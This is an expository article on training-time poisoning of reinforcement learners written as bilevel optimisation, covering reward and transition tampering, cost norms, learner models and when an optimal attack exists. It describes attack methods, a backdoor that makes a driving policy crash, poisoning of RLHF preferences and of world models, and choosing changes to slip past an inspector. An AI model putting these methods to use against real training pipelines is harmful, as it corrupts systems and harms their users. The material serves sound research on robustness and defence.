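# Attacks on reinforcement learners as bilevel optimisation problems: when an optimal attack exists and when it can be computed

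## Reinforcement learners, training-time attacks and bilevel problems

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, takes a series of actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and looks for the way of acting that brings the most reward in the long run. Someone who can alter the rewards, or other data the learner uses, can change what it learns. This is a training-time attack, or poisoning. A careful attacker wants to alter as little as possible, to save effort and escape notice, so must predict how the learner will respond to each possible alteration. That response is itself the solution of an optimisation problem, so the attacker faces one optimisation problem with another inside it, which is called a bilevel problem.

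Such problems raise two questions that are easy to confuse, although answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether an optimal attack exists, or whether attacks can only approach the infimum of the attacker's objective without attaining it. The second is whether an algorithm can find an optimal attack in reasonable time when one exists.

### The learner's task and its score

The usual model of the learner's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from s to s′ after that action, and a probability distribution for the starting state. A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions. At each step the learner observes the state, picks an action, collects the reward and moves to the next state. Jamieson's *Statistical RL* gives the example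 of navigation, where the state is the current location, the actions are the four compass directions, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy π assigns one action π(s) to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns each state a probability distribution from which the learner draws its action. The learner can usually do as well with deterministic policies alone. He and Cevher note in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that some deterministic policy maximises the long-run objective over an infinite horizon; *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the more guarded claim that this holds in "many settings". A finite MDP has |A|^|S| deterministic policies (the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states). This number is finite but can be enormous. With four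 actions and fifty states, it is about 10³⁰.

To compare policies, the learner needs a single number for each, the score ρ. There are two common versions. The discounted score counts a reward t steps ahead at γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, scale the discounted total by 1 − γ, so that the score is the expected value of

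(1 − γ) · [R(s₀, a₀) + γ · R(s₁, a₁) + γ² · R(s₂, a₂) + …].

With this scaling the weights add up to 1, so a learner that earns 1 at every step has a discounted score of 1 whatever γ is. The average-reward score is the expected total reward over N steps, divided by N, in the limit as N grows, with no discounting. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, prefer it for tasks that run in cycles or never end, such as managing an inventory.

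Both scores have a second form that matters a great deal for attacks. Let μ(s | π) be the occupancy of state s, the share of time that policy π spends there. In the discounted case this means

μ(s | π) = (1 − γ) · [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ · Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² · Pr(s₂ = s) + …],

and in the average-reward case it is the long-run fraction of steps spent in s. For a deterministic policy, either score is then

ρ(π, R) = Σₛ μ(s | π) · R(s, π(s)),

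the sum over states of occupancy times reward. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the paper just mentioned, use this formula to treat both cases at once. For stochastic policies one needs the occupancy of each state-action pair, which is how *AutoQD* (2025) defines the term, and the sum runs over pairs.

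For example, suppose a learner starts in room 1 of two rooms and at each step can stay or cross to the other room. Staying in room 2 gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. Under the policy "cross to room 2 and stay there", with γ = 0.9, the discounted occupancy is 0.1 for room 1 and 0.9 for room 2, so the discounted score is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The average-reward score is 1, because the single step in room 1 does not affect the long-run average. Staying in room 1 for ever scores 0 on both measures.

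Occupancy depends on the policy, the starting state and the transition probabilities, but not on the rewards, so scores are linear in the rewards. For example, if an attacker adds a reward of x for staying in room 1, the discounted score of staying there rises to x, and the score of crossing remains 0.9. If the attacker changes the transition probabilities instead, the occupancies change, and the scores are no longer linear in the attacker's changes.

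Occupancy can also be zero. If a learner never leaves room 1, its rule for room 2 has no effect on its score. Rakhsha and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming the MDP is ergodic, which in their setting guarantees that every policy spends some time in every state. Banihashem and colleagues allow them, so they have to specify what an attacker or reward designer should require of a policy in states it never visits.

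### Attacks during training and attacks afterwards

A test-time attack changes a finished policy's observations without changing the policy, for instance by adding noise to a camera image so that the policy acts as if it were in a different state. A training-time attack changes the policy itself by altering the experience the learner trains on. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses the older terms "causative" for attacks on the training data and "exploratory" for attacks that exploit a finished classifier.

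The distinction between training-time and test-time attacks is not perfectly clean, because a backdoor attack involves both. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial by MPI-SWS, describes how such an attack works. During training, the attacker teaches a policy to behave normally except in certain rare states. After deployment, the attacker brings about one of those states, perhaps by placing a sticker in the scene, and a driving policy accelerates into a crash.

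The same tutorial defines a training-time attack as one in which the attacker manipulates the learner's experience so that it learns a target policy, optionally keeping the manipulation as small as possible. This optional requirement makes the attack an optimisation problem. Sometimes the attacker only wants the learner to do badly, so any policy whose true score falls below some threshold will do. A crude way to achieve this is to flip the sign of every reward, which makes the worst policy look like the best one. This works without any calculation, but it does not limit the size of the manipulation.

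Behaviour-cloning learners are easy to poison for a different reason. They copy the actions in a record of someone else's behaviour, so the attacker only has to write the desired actions into that record. Most reinforcement learners instead infer from rewards which actions are worth taking, so the attacker has to find rewards under which the target policy is the best.

### One optimisation problem inside another

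Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, sets out the general problem in terms of a leader and a follower. The leader chooses x from a set X. The follower sees x and chooses y from a set K(x) so as to minimise its own objective f(x, y). Write S(x) for the set of all the follower's best choices. The leader then solves

minimise F(x, y) subject to x ∈ X and y ∈ S(x), where S(x) = the set of y ∈ K(x) that minimise f(x, y).

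The leader's problem is the upper level and the follower's is the lower level. In an attack on a reinforcement learner, x is the tampered reward function (or transition function, or data set), y is the policy that the learner adopts, and f is the negative of the learner's score, since the learner maximises. F measures what the attacker cares about, usually the size of the change and whether the policy is the desired one. Salas points out that the lower level can simply be the leader's model for predicting a response, so the problem need not be seen as a game. This reading suits poisoning, where the learner does not account for an opponent.

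The formulation does not specify which choice the follower takes when S(x) contains several, and the leader's result depends on that choice. The *optimistic* formulation assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the leader in effect picks y from S(x) as well. The *pessimistic* formulation assumes that the follower takes whichever of its best choices is worst for the leader.

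An example from Salas shows the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic readings. The leader minimises |x| + y, and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower picks 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and every y is equally good when x = 0. On the optimistic reading, the follower picks y = 0 at x = 0, so the leader chooses x = 0 and its objective is 0. On the pessimistic reading, the follower picks y = 1 at x = 0, so the objective there is 1, while at a slightly negative x it is only |x|. The leader can bring the objective as close to 0 as it likes but never reach it, so no optimal choice exists.

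The two-room example behaves in the same way. Suppose that the attacker wants the learner to stay in room 1 and can only add an extra reward x for staying there. The learner leaves if x is below 0.9, stays if x is above 0.9, and is indifferent if x equals 0.9. If the learner stays when indifferent, the optimal attack is to add 0.9, the smallest reward that succeeds. If it leaves when indifferent, every reward above 0.9 succeeds but 0.9 fails, so there is no smallest successful reward and therefore no optimal attack.

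Whether an algorithm can find the best attack is a separate question from whether one exists, and two notions from the theory of computation and optimisation describe the extremes of difficulty. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists, although particular instances may still be easy.

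A *convex programme* minimises a convex function over a convex set. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two points on it, and a set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. Every local minimum of a convex programme is also a global one, so a method that keeps reducing the objective cannot get stuck at a minimum that is only local. Standard software solves many large cases. The simplest kind is a linear programme, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear.

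### From duopolies to poisoned training data

The terms leader and follower come from economics. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot described two firms that sell the same good and choose their output at the same time. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg changed the model by letting one firm know the other's decision problem and plan around it. With Salas's formulas, a price of 13 minus total output and a production cost of 1 per unit, each Cournot firm produces 4 units and earns 16. Stackelberg's leader produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9. The leader gains only from knowing how the other firm will respond, and an attacker who knows how a learner learns is in the same position.

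The mathematical treatment of bilevel problems came in the 1970s. Bracken and McGill (1973), in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, looked for conditions under which such problems are convex. *An Explicit Solution to the Multi-Level Programming Problem*, a report from George Washington University, credits Candler and Townsley with first defining multi-level programming, in which several optimisation problems follow one another in a fixed order.

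The first of these bilevel problems to use an MDP had a benevolent leader. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an "interested party", such as a teacher who hands out gold stars or a firm that offers discounts. This party cannot command the agent, but it can add a non-negative payment to the reward of each state, within a limited budget. The agent then adopts a policy that is optimal for the original rewards plus the payments, and the interested party wants that policy to be as good as possible by its own, different standard.

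This problem is NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes prove it by reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the greatest total value under a weight limit. In the reduction, the agent decides whether to take each item. Taking an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the interested party the item's value, and the payment budget is the weight limit. If the interested party has already chosen a policy, a linear programme finds the payments that induce it. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) treats that case. The general problem is harder because the interested party doesn't know which of the many attractive policies it can induce within the budget.

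Zhang and Parkes also had to deal with ties. Their basic definition is optimistic, since it counts a policy as taught even if it is only tied for the agent's best. For cases where the agent can't be relied on to break ties in favour of the desired policy, they add a constraint that the desired action must beat each alternative by at least a small amount ε in every state. In the two-room example, a similar margin would turn "anything above 0.9" into "at least 0.9 + ε", so a smallest sufficient payment would exist again.

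Bilevel problems with a hostile leader came from a different area of machine learning. Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of data by the widest possible gap. Their attacker inserts one extra training point and moves it to maximise the classifier's error on a separate set of examples, assuming the machine retrains to its optimum after every move. The attacker's objective is not convex, so Biggio and colleagues increased it step by step, using the machine's optimality conditions to predict how the trained classifier would shift. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show. The method finds good local maxima but does not guarantee the best attack.

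Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote the attack as a bilevel problem. At the upper level, the attacker chooses training data to minimise how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants plus how far the data are from the originals. The lower level is the learner's own training problem. They noted that this is machine teaching with a malicious teacher. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines machine teaching as finding an optimal training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model.

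Mei and Zhu replace the inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum of a well-behaved constrained problem. If the problem is also convex, they hold only at an optimum, so requiring the model to satisfy them is equivalent to requiring it to minimise the learner's objective. This leaves a problem with one level. Mei and Zhu then use the conditions to calculate how the model changes when the data change slightly, and adjust the data by gradient steps. The single-level problem need not be convex, so the steps may still end in a local optimum.

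For ordinary linear regression, the optimal attack can even be written as a formula. In one example, an attacker wants to hide the downward trend in a century of records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes to the data, the optimal attack spreads small alterations over the years. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it alters a single year. The optimal attack therefore depends on how the changes are measured, which the bilevel formulation does not specify.

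The gradient method needs a learned model that changes smoothly with the data, but a deterministic policy changes in jumps. In the two-room example, the learner's policy stays the same for every payment below 0.9 and then switches, so the slope is zero wherever it exists. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore describe the learner's optimum using inequalities between the scores of policies.

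## How an attack on a learner is written as a bilevel problem

Writing an attack as a bilevel problem requires specifying what the attacker can change, what it wants to achieve, how its changes are penalised, and how the learner responds. A small difference in any of these choices can determine whether an optimal attack exists or whether it can be computed.

### What the attacker changes

In most studies, the attacker replaces the original reward function R̄ with another, R, and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. The scores are then linear in the attacker's changes.

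For some tasks it is more natural to change the transitions. Rakhsha and colleagues mention inventory management, where supply and demand determine the next state, and conversational agents, whose state is the conversation so far. The mathematics is harder here because the occupancies become unknowns, and the equations that tie them to the new transition probabilities multiply one unknown by another. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, study a more limited attacker. It intercepts the next state and, with probability δ, replaces it with a random state that the learner could have reached. The learner then experiences the transition probabilities

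(1 − δ) · P(s, a, s′) + δ · U(s′),

where U is the uniform distribution over the reachable states. The attacker can choose a different δ for each state-action pair, but that is one number per pair instead of a whole distribution.

An attacker can also tamper with recorded data. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), Ma, Zhang and colleagues consider a learner that trains on a fixed list of entries, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Their attacker edits only the rewards. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Sun and Zheng attack the world model that an agent uses for planning, which is a learned predictor of the next state. Their attacker edits the recorded next states in at most a fixed fraction of the entries. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also lists attacks on actions,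 in which the attacker alters the learner's action before it takes effect.

### What the attacker wants

The most specific goal is a target policy, written π†, which fixes the action in every state. An attacker with looser requirements can name a set of admissible policies and accept any of them. An attacker who only wants to do harm tries to minimise the true score ρ(π, R̄), which is the score of the learner's new policy under the original rewards. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes indiscriminate attacks on a model's overall performance from targeted attacks.

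An attacker who wants to do harm has to choose which bad policy to force, because some are harder to force than others. Hu and colleagues add that an attacker who targets a world model may know a bad policy but find no model close to the true dynamics that would lead a planner to it.

### What the change costs

The usual cost of a reward attack is a norm of the change,

‖R − R̄‖ₚ = (Σ |R(s, a) − R̄(s, a)|ᵖ)^(1/p),

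where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. With p = 1 the cost is the total of the absolute changes, with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest single change.

The two-room example shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to stay in room 1, and wants staying to beat leaving by a margin of 0.1 in discounted score. It can raise the reward for staying in room 1 by x, cut the reward for leaving room 1 by u, and cut the reward for staying in room 2 by y. Staying then scores x, while crossing and staying in room 2 scores 0.9 · (1 − y) − 0.1u. The attack succeeds if x + 0.1u + 0.9y is at least 1. The cheapest ways to reach 1 are:

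| Norm | x (stay in room 1) | u (leave room 1) | y (stay in room 2) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p = 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| p = ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values in the last column are in different units, so they cannot be compared. The p = 1 norm suits an attacker that wants to limit the total reward it adds or removes. The p = ∞ norm suits an attacker that wants to avoid an inspector who flags any single reward that is too far off. Such an inspector allows many moderate changes, and the optimal attack under this norm makes three.

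For a recorded data set, the norm is taken over entries instead of state-action pairs. If an action appears n times in some state, the attacker can shift its average reward by d by changing the reward in each of the n entries by d. The norm of this change is nd for p = 1, √n · d for p = 2, and d for p = ∞. With T entries in the data set, the bounds that Ma and colleagues prove for the whole attack grow in proportion to T for p = 1 and to √T for p = 2, and do not grow with T for p = ∞.

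When the learner is still interacting with its environment, every step at which the attacker tampers adds to the attack's cost. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore consider the cumulative p = 1 cost most relevant in this setting. The p = 1 attack in the table would be a bad choice here, because the learner would stay in room 1 for ever and collect the extra reward at every step. To avoid this, they require the attacker to leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and to lower the rewards for other actions, so that the attack adds cost only when the learner takes one of those other actions.

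*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) uses two budgets instead of one norm, one for the number of training steps at which the attacker tampers and one for the largest change at any step. All these measures are proxies for what the attacker cares about, such as the chance of detection, and a defender may monitor a different quantity.

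### How the learner responds

The simplest model of the learner is an exact planner. It receives the tampered MDP and adopts a deterministic policy with the highest score. A near-optimal planner may adopt any policy in the near-optimal set. Banihashem and colleagues use the strict version of this set,

N(R) = {π : ρ(π, R) > max ρ(π′, R) − ε},

where the maximum is over all deterministic policies π′. This model allows for a learner that stops slightly short of the optimum.

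In the attack by Ma and colleagues, the learner uses data to estimate the MDP's rewards by least squares and its transition probabilities by maximum likelihood, then plans as if both estimates were correct. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore has two others below it, one for estimation and one for planning. The estimation problem is easy to remove when the MDP is finite, because the least-squares estimate for a state-action pair is the average of its recorded rewards. The estimated transition probabilities do not depend on the rewards, so the attacker can compute them in advance.

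Other learners find out about the MDP by acting in it. The standard measure of their performance is *regret*, the reward they have missed by not following the best policy from the start. After T steps with rewards r₀, r₁, …, it is

Regret(T) = ρ* · T − (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}),

where ρ* is the highest average-reward score in the MDP that the learner experiences. A low-regret learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per step tends to zero. It may go on exploring for ever and never settle on one policy. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore count the steps at which its action differs from the target policy's, and call the attack successful if their share of all steps tends to zero.

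An attacker can use the same kind of tampered MDP against a low-regret learner as against a planner. If the target policy beats every other policy by ε in the tampered MDP, Rakhsha and colleagues show that the expected number of mismatched steps is at most

(μ_max / ε) · (expected regret + 2v).

Here μ_max is the largest occupancy that any neighbour policy gives to the state where it differs from the target, and v measures how much the starting state matters under the target policy. The learner loses some reward each time it deviates from the target policy, so a learner with little regret cannot deviate often. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

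Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, call an MDP attackable if, against any low-regret learner, the attacker can make both its total cost and the number of episodes in which the learner strays from the target policy grow more slowly than the total number of episodes. They also bound the tampered rewards, so an attacker cannot always succeed by making the changes large enough.

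### Three reward attacks written out

With these choices in place, the general reward attack is

minimise F(R, π) over R and π, subject to π being a policy that maximises ρ(π′, R) over all π′,

where F combines the cost of the change with the attacker's opinion of the policy. As written, the problem is optimistic, since the attacker chooses among the learner's tied policies. Three versions of it matter for the results on existence and computation.

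The first forces a target policy with a margin:

minimise ‖R − R̄‖ₚ over R, subject to ρ(π†, R) ≥ ρ(π, R) + ε for every deterministic policy π other than π†.

Rakhsha and colleagues pose this problem, in which the policy is no longer a variable because the attacker has already chosen it. The constraint holds exactly when π† is the only policy in the strict near-optimal set N(R), so the margin ensures that the attack also works on a learner that falls short of the optimum by less than ε. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) note in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* that the solution is unique when p = 2 and the MDP is ergodic.

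This constraint is too strict if some policies never visit certain states. In the two-room example, the two deterministic policies that keep the learner in room 1 always tie, so neither can beat the other by a margin. Banihashem and colleagues solve this by requiring only that every policy in N(R) agree with π† in the states that π† visits.

The second problem forces an admissible set. Banihashem and colleagues write it as

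minimise over R the largest value of ‖R − R̄‖₂ − λ · ρ(π, R̄) over all π in N(R), subject to every policy in N(R) being admissible.

The number λ ≥ 0 converts true score into units of reward change. The norm does not depend on π, so the largest value comes from the near-optimal policy with the worst true score. In this pessimistic formulation, the result is at least as good as the objective value, whichever near-optimal policy the learner picks.

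The leader in Banihashem and colleagues' problem is a benevolent reward designer rather than an attacker. The designer wants the learner to avoid certain actions, such as stepping on the edge of a cliff, and otherwise to do its original task well. Because the designer wants a high true score, that score enters the minimisation with a minus sign. The designer specifies a set of allowed actions for each state, and a policy is admissible if it takes an allowed action in every state it visits.

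The target-policy attack is the special case of this problem in which λ = 0, so that only the size of the change counts, and the only action allowed in each state is the one π† takes. A policy that takes the allowed action in every state it visits will visit the same states as π† and take the same actions there. The admissible policies are therefore exactly those that agree with π† in the states π† visits, as in the corrected version of the first problem. In an ergodic MDP, π† is the only admissible policy.

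Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also extend their attack from one target policy to a set, but only if all the policies in the set visit the same states. Without this restriction, rewards designed for one target policy can lead the learner to follow another into states where the attack does not work, so the attacker has to try the policies one at a time.

The third problem damages the true score:

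minimise over R the largest value of ρ(π, R̄) over all π in N(R), subject to ‖R − R̄‖ₚ ≤ B.

Here B is the attacker's budget. Xu and colleagues fix the budget because a larger one can allow a lower score, so there may be no attack that minimises both the budget and the score. Hu and colleagues instead add a penalty to the objective, so their attacker minimises the true score plus a weight times the world model's deviation from the true dynamics. Changing the sign of the true score turns the attack into help for the learner. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, formulate the problem of a designer who alters the rewards to help a learner with its original task. The learner optimises the altered rewards, as it does under attack, but the designer maximises the true score.

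In the two-room example, the true score is 0 whether the learner stays in room 1 or goes back and forth between the rooms forever. With p = 2 and a margin of 0.1, the attack cost is about 0.74 to make the learner stay and about 0.91 to make it go back and forth. An attacker who only wants a true score of 0 should make the learner stay, but has to compute both costs to know this.

### What the lower level leaves out

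Real learners may not reach an optimum or even come close to one. The near-optimal set covers learners that fall short by less than ε, but a learner that falls further short may adopt a policy that the attack's guarantee does not cover. Xu and colleagues point out that there is little theory on when current deep reinforcement learning algorithms succeed, so they assume that, after enough training in any fixed environment, the learner is very likely to have a near-optimal policy and to have acted almost optimally most of the time. This assumption is plausible for a working algorithm.

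The lower level also assumes a naive learner, which treats the tampered rewards as the true ones. A learner that suspects an attack could optimise something else, and *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* starts from that possibility. The lower level of the attacker's problem would then no longer describe what the learner optimises.

The attacker has to know a great deal. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that it knows the original rewards and transition probabilities, and call this assumption standard in the literature. Ma and colleagues assume that it sees the whole data set and knows how the learner forms its estimates. Li and colleagues find such knowledge less realistic in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because a reinforcement learner usually gathers its data as it learns. Xu and colleagues object that even the learner may not know the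 dynamics, and that some earlier attacks take at least as much computing power as the training itself.

Hu and colleagues defend the assumption of a well-informed attacker as a worst case, which is useful for testing a system's robustness. The assumption is also reasonable for the hardness results, because if an optimal attack is hard to compute for an attacker who knows the whole MDP, it will be no easier for one who knows less. The criticism has more force against results showing that an attack needs few resources or is easy, since these depend on information that a real attacker might not have.

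### Replacing the lower level

A bilevel problem is difficult to solve directly because checking a single candidate attack requires solving the learner's problem. Researchers therefore try to replace the lower level with something simpler.

The most direct way to replace the learner's optimisation problem is with a list of inequalities. To force a target policy, for example, the attacker requires the target to beat every rival policy by ε. Each inequality is linear in the rewards if the transition probabilities are fixed. This approach requires a finite MDP, known occupancies and a target chosen in advance. There are |A|^|S| − 1 rivals, usually far too many to list, but in an ergodic MDP it is enough to compare the target with its neighbour policies. An admissible set does not give such a list, because the attacker has not chosen a single target policy.

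Ma and colleagues use optimality conditions instead. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward, without the factor 1 − γ, for taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation: each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. "Best action" involves a maximum, which is not linear. But the attacker wants the target's action to be the best, so it can write that action in directly and add inequalities to make sure it is:

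Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · Q(s′, π†(s′)) for all s and a, with the sum over s′,

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for all s and all other actions a.

The constraints are now linear in R and Q together. Ma and colleagues give an example with two states in which staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, with γ = 0.9 and one recorded entry per state-action pair. The attacker wants the learner always to prefer moving by a margin of at least ε = 1. The optimal attack for p = 2 swaps the two rewards. Moving forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while staying once and then moving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the margin is exactly 1. All four rewards change by 1, so the Euclidean norm of the change is 2.

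These conditions are stricter than the attacker's original aim, which only required the target to be the unique optimal policy. The margin keeps the set of successful attacks closed, but it can raise the attack cost. The conditions also apply in every state, including those that the target never visits. If a policy differs from the target in one state, its discounted score is lower than the target's by the gap in Q times the policy's own occupancy of that state. A margin of 1 in Q is therefore a very small margin in score if the policy rarely visits that state.

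Another way to get a usable optimality condition is to assume a different learner. Suppose that it maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number τ > 0, for the randomness of its actions. With finitely many states and actions, its optimal policy is then the Boltzmann policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability

exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), with the sum over all actions b,

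where Q now includes future bonuses. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use this formula to calculate how the upper-level objective changes with the rewards. The bonus removes both the ties and the jumps that make deterministic policies difficult. On the other hand, a Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability, so the attacker can make a deterministic target likely but can never force it exactly. If the learner's neural network cannot represent the Boltzmann policy, the calculation also has an error, which Saxena and colleagues bound under further assumptions.

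Such assumptions are common. In Saxena and colleagues' comparison of earlier methods, several require finite state and action spaces, and one requires the learner to have a unique best response. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most analyses of bilevel optimisation require smoothness, convexity or another strong regularity condition at the lower level. This is a problem because, as Shen and colleagues explain, a learner's discounted return is not concave in its policy, so the usual way of differentiating the best response does not apply.

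Their alternative is a penalty. Instead of requiring the policy to be optimal, they add its shortfall to the objective and minimise

F(R, π) + κ · [max ρ(π′, R) − ρ(π, R)]

over R and π together. (They use the unscaled return, which only changes the size of κ.) The bracket is zero when π is optimal and positive otherwise. If F is bounded, a large enough κ guarantees that a minimiser also solves a relaxed version of the original problem, in which the learner may fall short of the optimum by a small amount δ. The required κ grows in proportion to 1/δ. To use gradients, Shen and colleagues also assume that all of the learner's optimal policies respond alike to a small change in the rewards. This can fail at a tie, but a bonus like the one for randomness makes the optimal policy unique and so rules ties out.

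The penalty weight κ matters even in the two-room example. Suppose the attacker adds a reward x, between 0 and 0.9, for staying in room 1 and fixes π as the policy of staying there. The penalised objective is x + κ · (0.9 − x). If κ is below 1, the minimum is at x = 0 and the learner leaves. If κ is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0.9, where the learner is indifferent and may still leave. The penalty method is optimistic because it needs only one near-optimal policy that suits the attacker, whereas the admissible-set problem requires every near-optimal policy to be acceptable. An attacker who uses a penalty therefore still has to add a margin to be sure of success. Li and colleagues do so by penalising violations of the margin inequalities, with a weight that increases as their algorithm runs.

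## When a cheapest attack exists

The smallest useful example of a reward attack has one state and two actions. The true rewards are 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the attacker wants the learner to take action 2. Because there is one state, a deterministic policy's discounted score and average-reward score both equal the reward of the action it takes. The attacker's cost is the Euclidean distance between the true rewards (1, 0) and the tampered rewards (r₁, r₂). The learner may fall short of the best score by up to ε = 0.1.

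The learner's choice depends only on the gap g = r₂ − r₁, which is −1 before the attack. The cheapest way to raise the gap to g is to lower r₁ and raise r₂ by (1 + g)/2 each, at a cost of (1 + g)/√2. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest gap that works, and two conventions decide what "works" means. On the pessimistic reading, every near-optimal policy has to take action 2, while on the optimistic reading one such policy is enough. The strict near-optimal set leaves out a policy that falls short by exactly 0.1, and the closed set includes it. Combining these conventions gives four cases, which follow from the definitions by simple arithmetic (they are a derivation, not an example from the literature):

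| Reading | Near-optimal set | The attack works if | Infimum of the cost | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Strict | g ≥ 0.1 | 1.1/√2 ≈ 0.778 | (0.45, 0.55) |
| Pessimistic | Closed | g > 0.1 | 1.1/√2 ≈ 0.778 | None |
| Optimistic | Closed | g ≥ −0.1 | 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.636 | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Optimistic | Strict | g > −0.1 | 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.636 | None |

The rewards (0.45, 0.55) make action 1 exactly 0.1 worse than action 2. The strict set then contains only action 2, so the attack works. The closed set still contains action 1, so the learner may keep taking it. Any larger gap works against the closed set, and the attacker can bring the cost as close to 0.778 as it likes. But these attacks converge on the one with a gap of exactly 0.1, which fails, so the closed set has no cheapest attack. On the optimistic reading, action 2 only has to enter the near-optimal set. Including the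 boundary now helps the attacker, so a cheapest attack exists for the closed set but not for the strict set.

When there is no cheapest attack, the attacker can still succeed at a cost arbitrarily close to the infimum. But a numerical search for the minimum may converge to the limit point, where the attack fails.

### Lower semicontinuity and the optimistic case

Let φ(R) be the attacker's value function, which gives the attacker's objective for each tampered reward function R once the learner's response has been put in. In the example it equals the cost where the attack works and infinity where it fails. The function φ is lower semicontinuous at R if, for every sequence of reward functions R₁, R₂, … that converges to R,

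φ(R) ≤ lim inf φ(Rₖ).

The value is allowed to drop suddenly at R, but not to jump up there. With the strict set and the pessimistic reading, φ drops to 0.778 at (0.45, 0.55) from infinity at nearby points with a smaller gap. With the closed set, φ jumps to infinity at (0.45, 0.55) from close to 0.778 at nearby points with a slightly larger gap.

By the Weierstrass theorem, a lower semicontinuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its minimum. For the rewards of a finite MDP, compact means closed and bounded. To prove the theorem, we take a sequence of attacks whose values under φ approach the infimum. Because the set is compact, some subsequence converges to an attack R in the set. By lower semicontinuity, φ(R) is no greater than the limit of the values, which is the infimum, so R attains it. An optimal attack therefore exists if φ is lower semicontinuous and the attacker chooses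 from a non-empty compact set.

For optimistic problems, the first check is usually easy. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimistic value function is lower semicontinuous if the leader's objective F and the follower's objective f are continuous and the follower chooses from a fixed compact set Y.

1. Take leader's choices xₖ that converge to x, and keep only a subsequence along which φ(xₖ) tends to its lim inf. For each k, let yₖ be the follower's best response that suits the leader most, so that φ(xₖ) = F(xₖ, yₖ).
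2. Because Y is compact, a subsequence of the yₖ converges to some y in Y.
3. This y is a best response to x. Each yₖ satisfies f(xₖ, yₖ) ≤ f(xₖ, z) for every z in Y, and continuity preserves the inequality in the limit.
4. An optimistic leader at x can count on y or something better, so φ(x) ≤ F(x, y), and F(x, y) is the limit of φ(xₖ).

The third step is a simple version of Berge's maximum theorem, which describes how the solutions of an optimisation problem change with its parameters. It shows that the set of best responses is *outer semicontinuous*, which means that if xₖ converges to x, any limit of best responses to xₖ is a best response to x.

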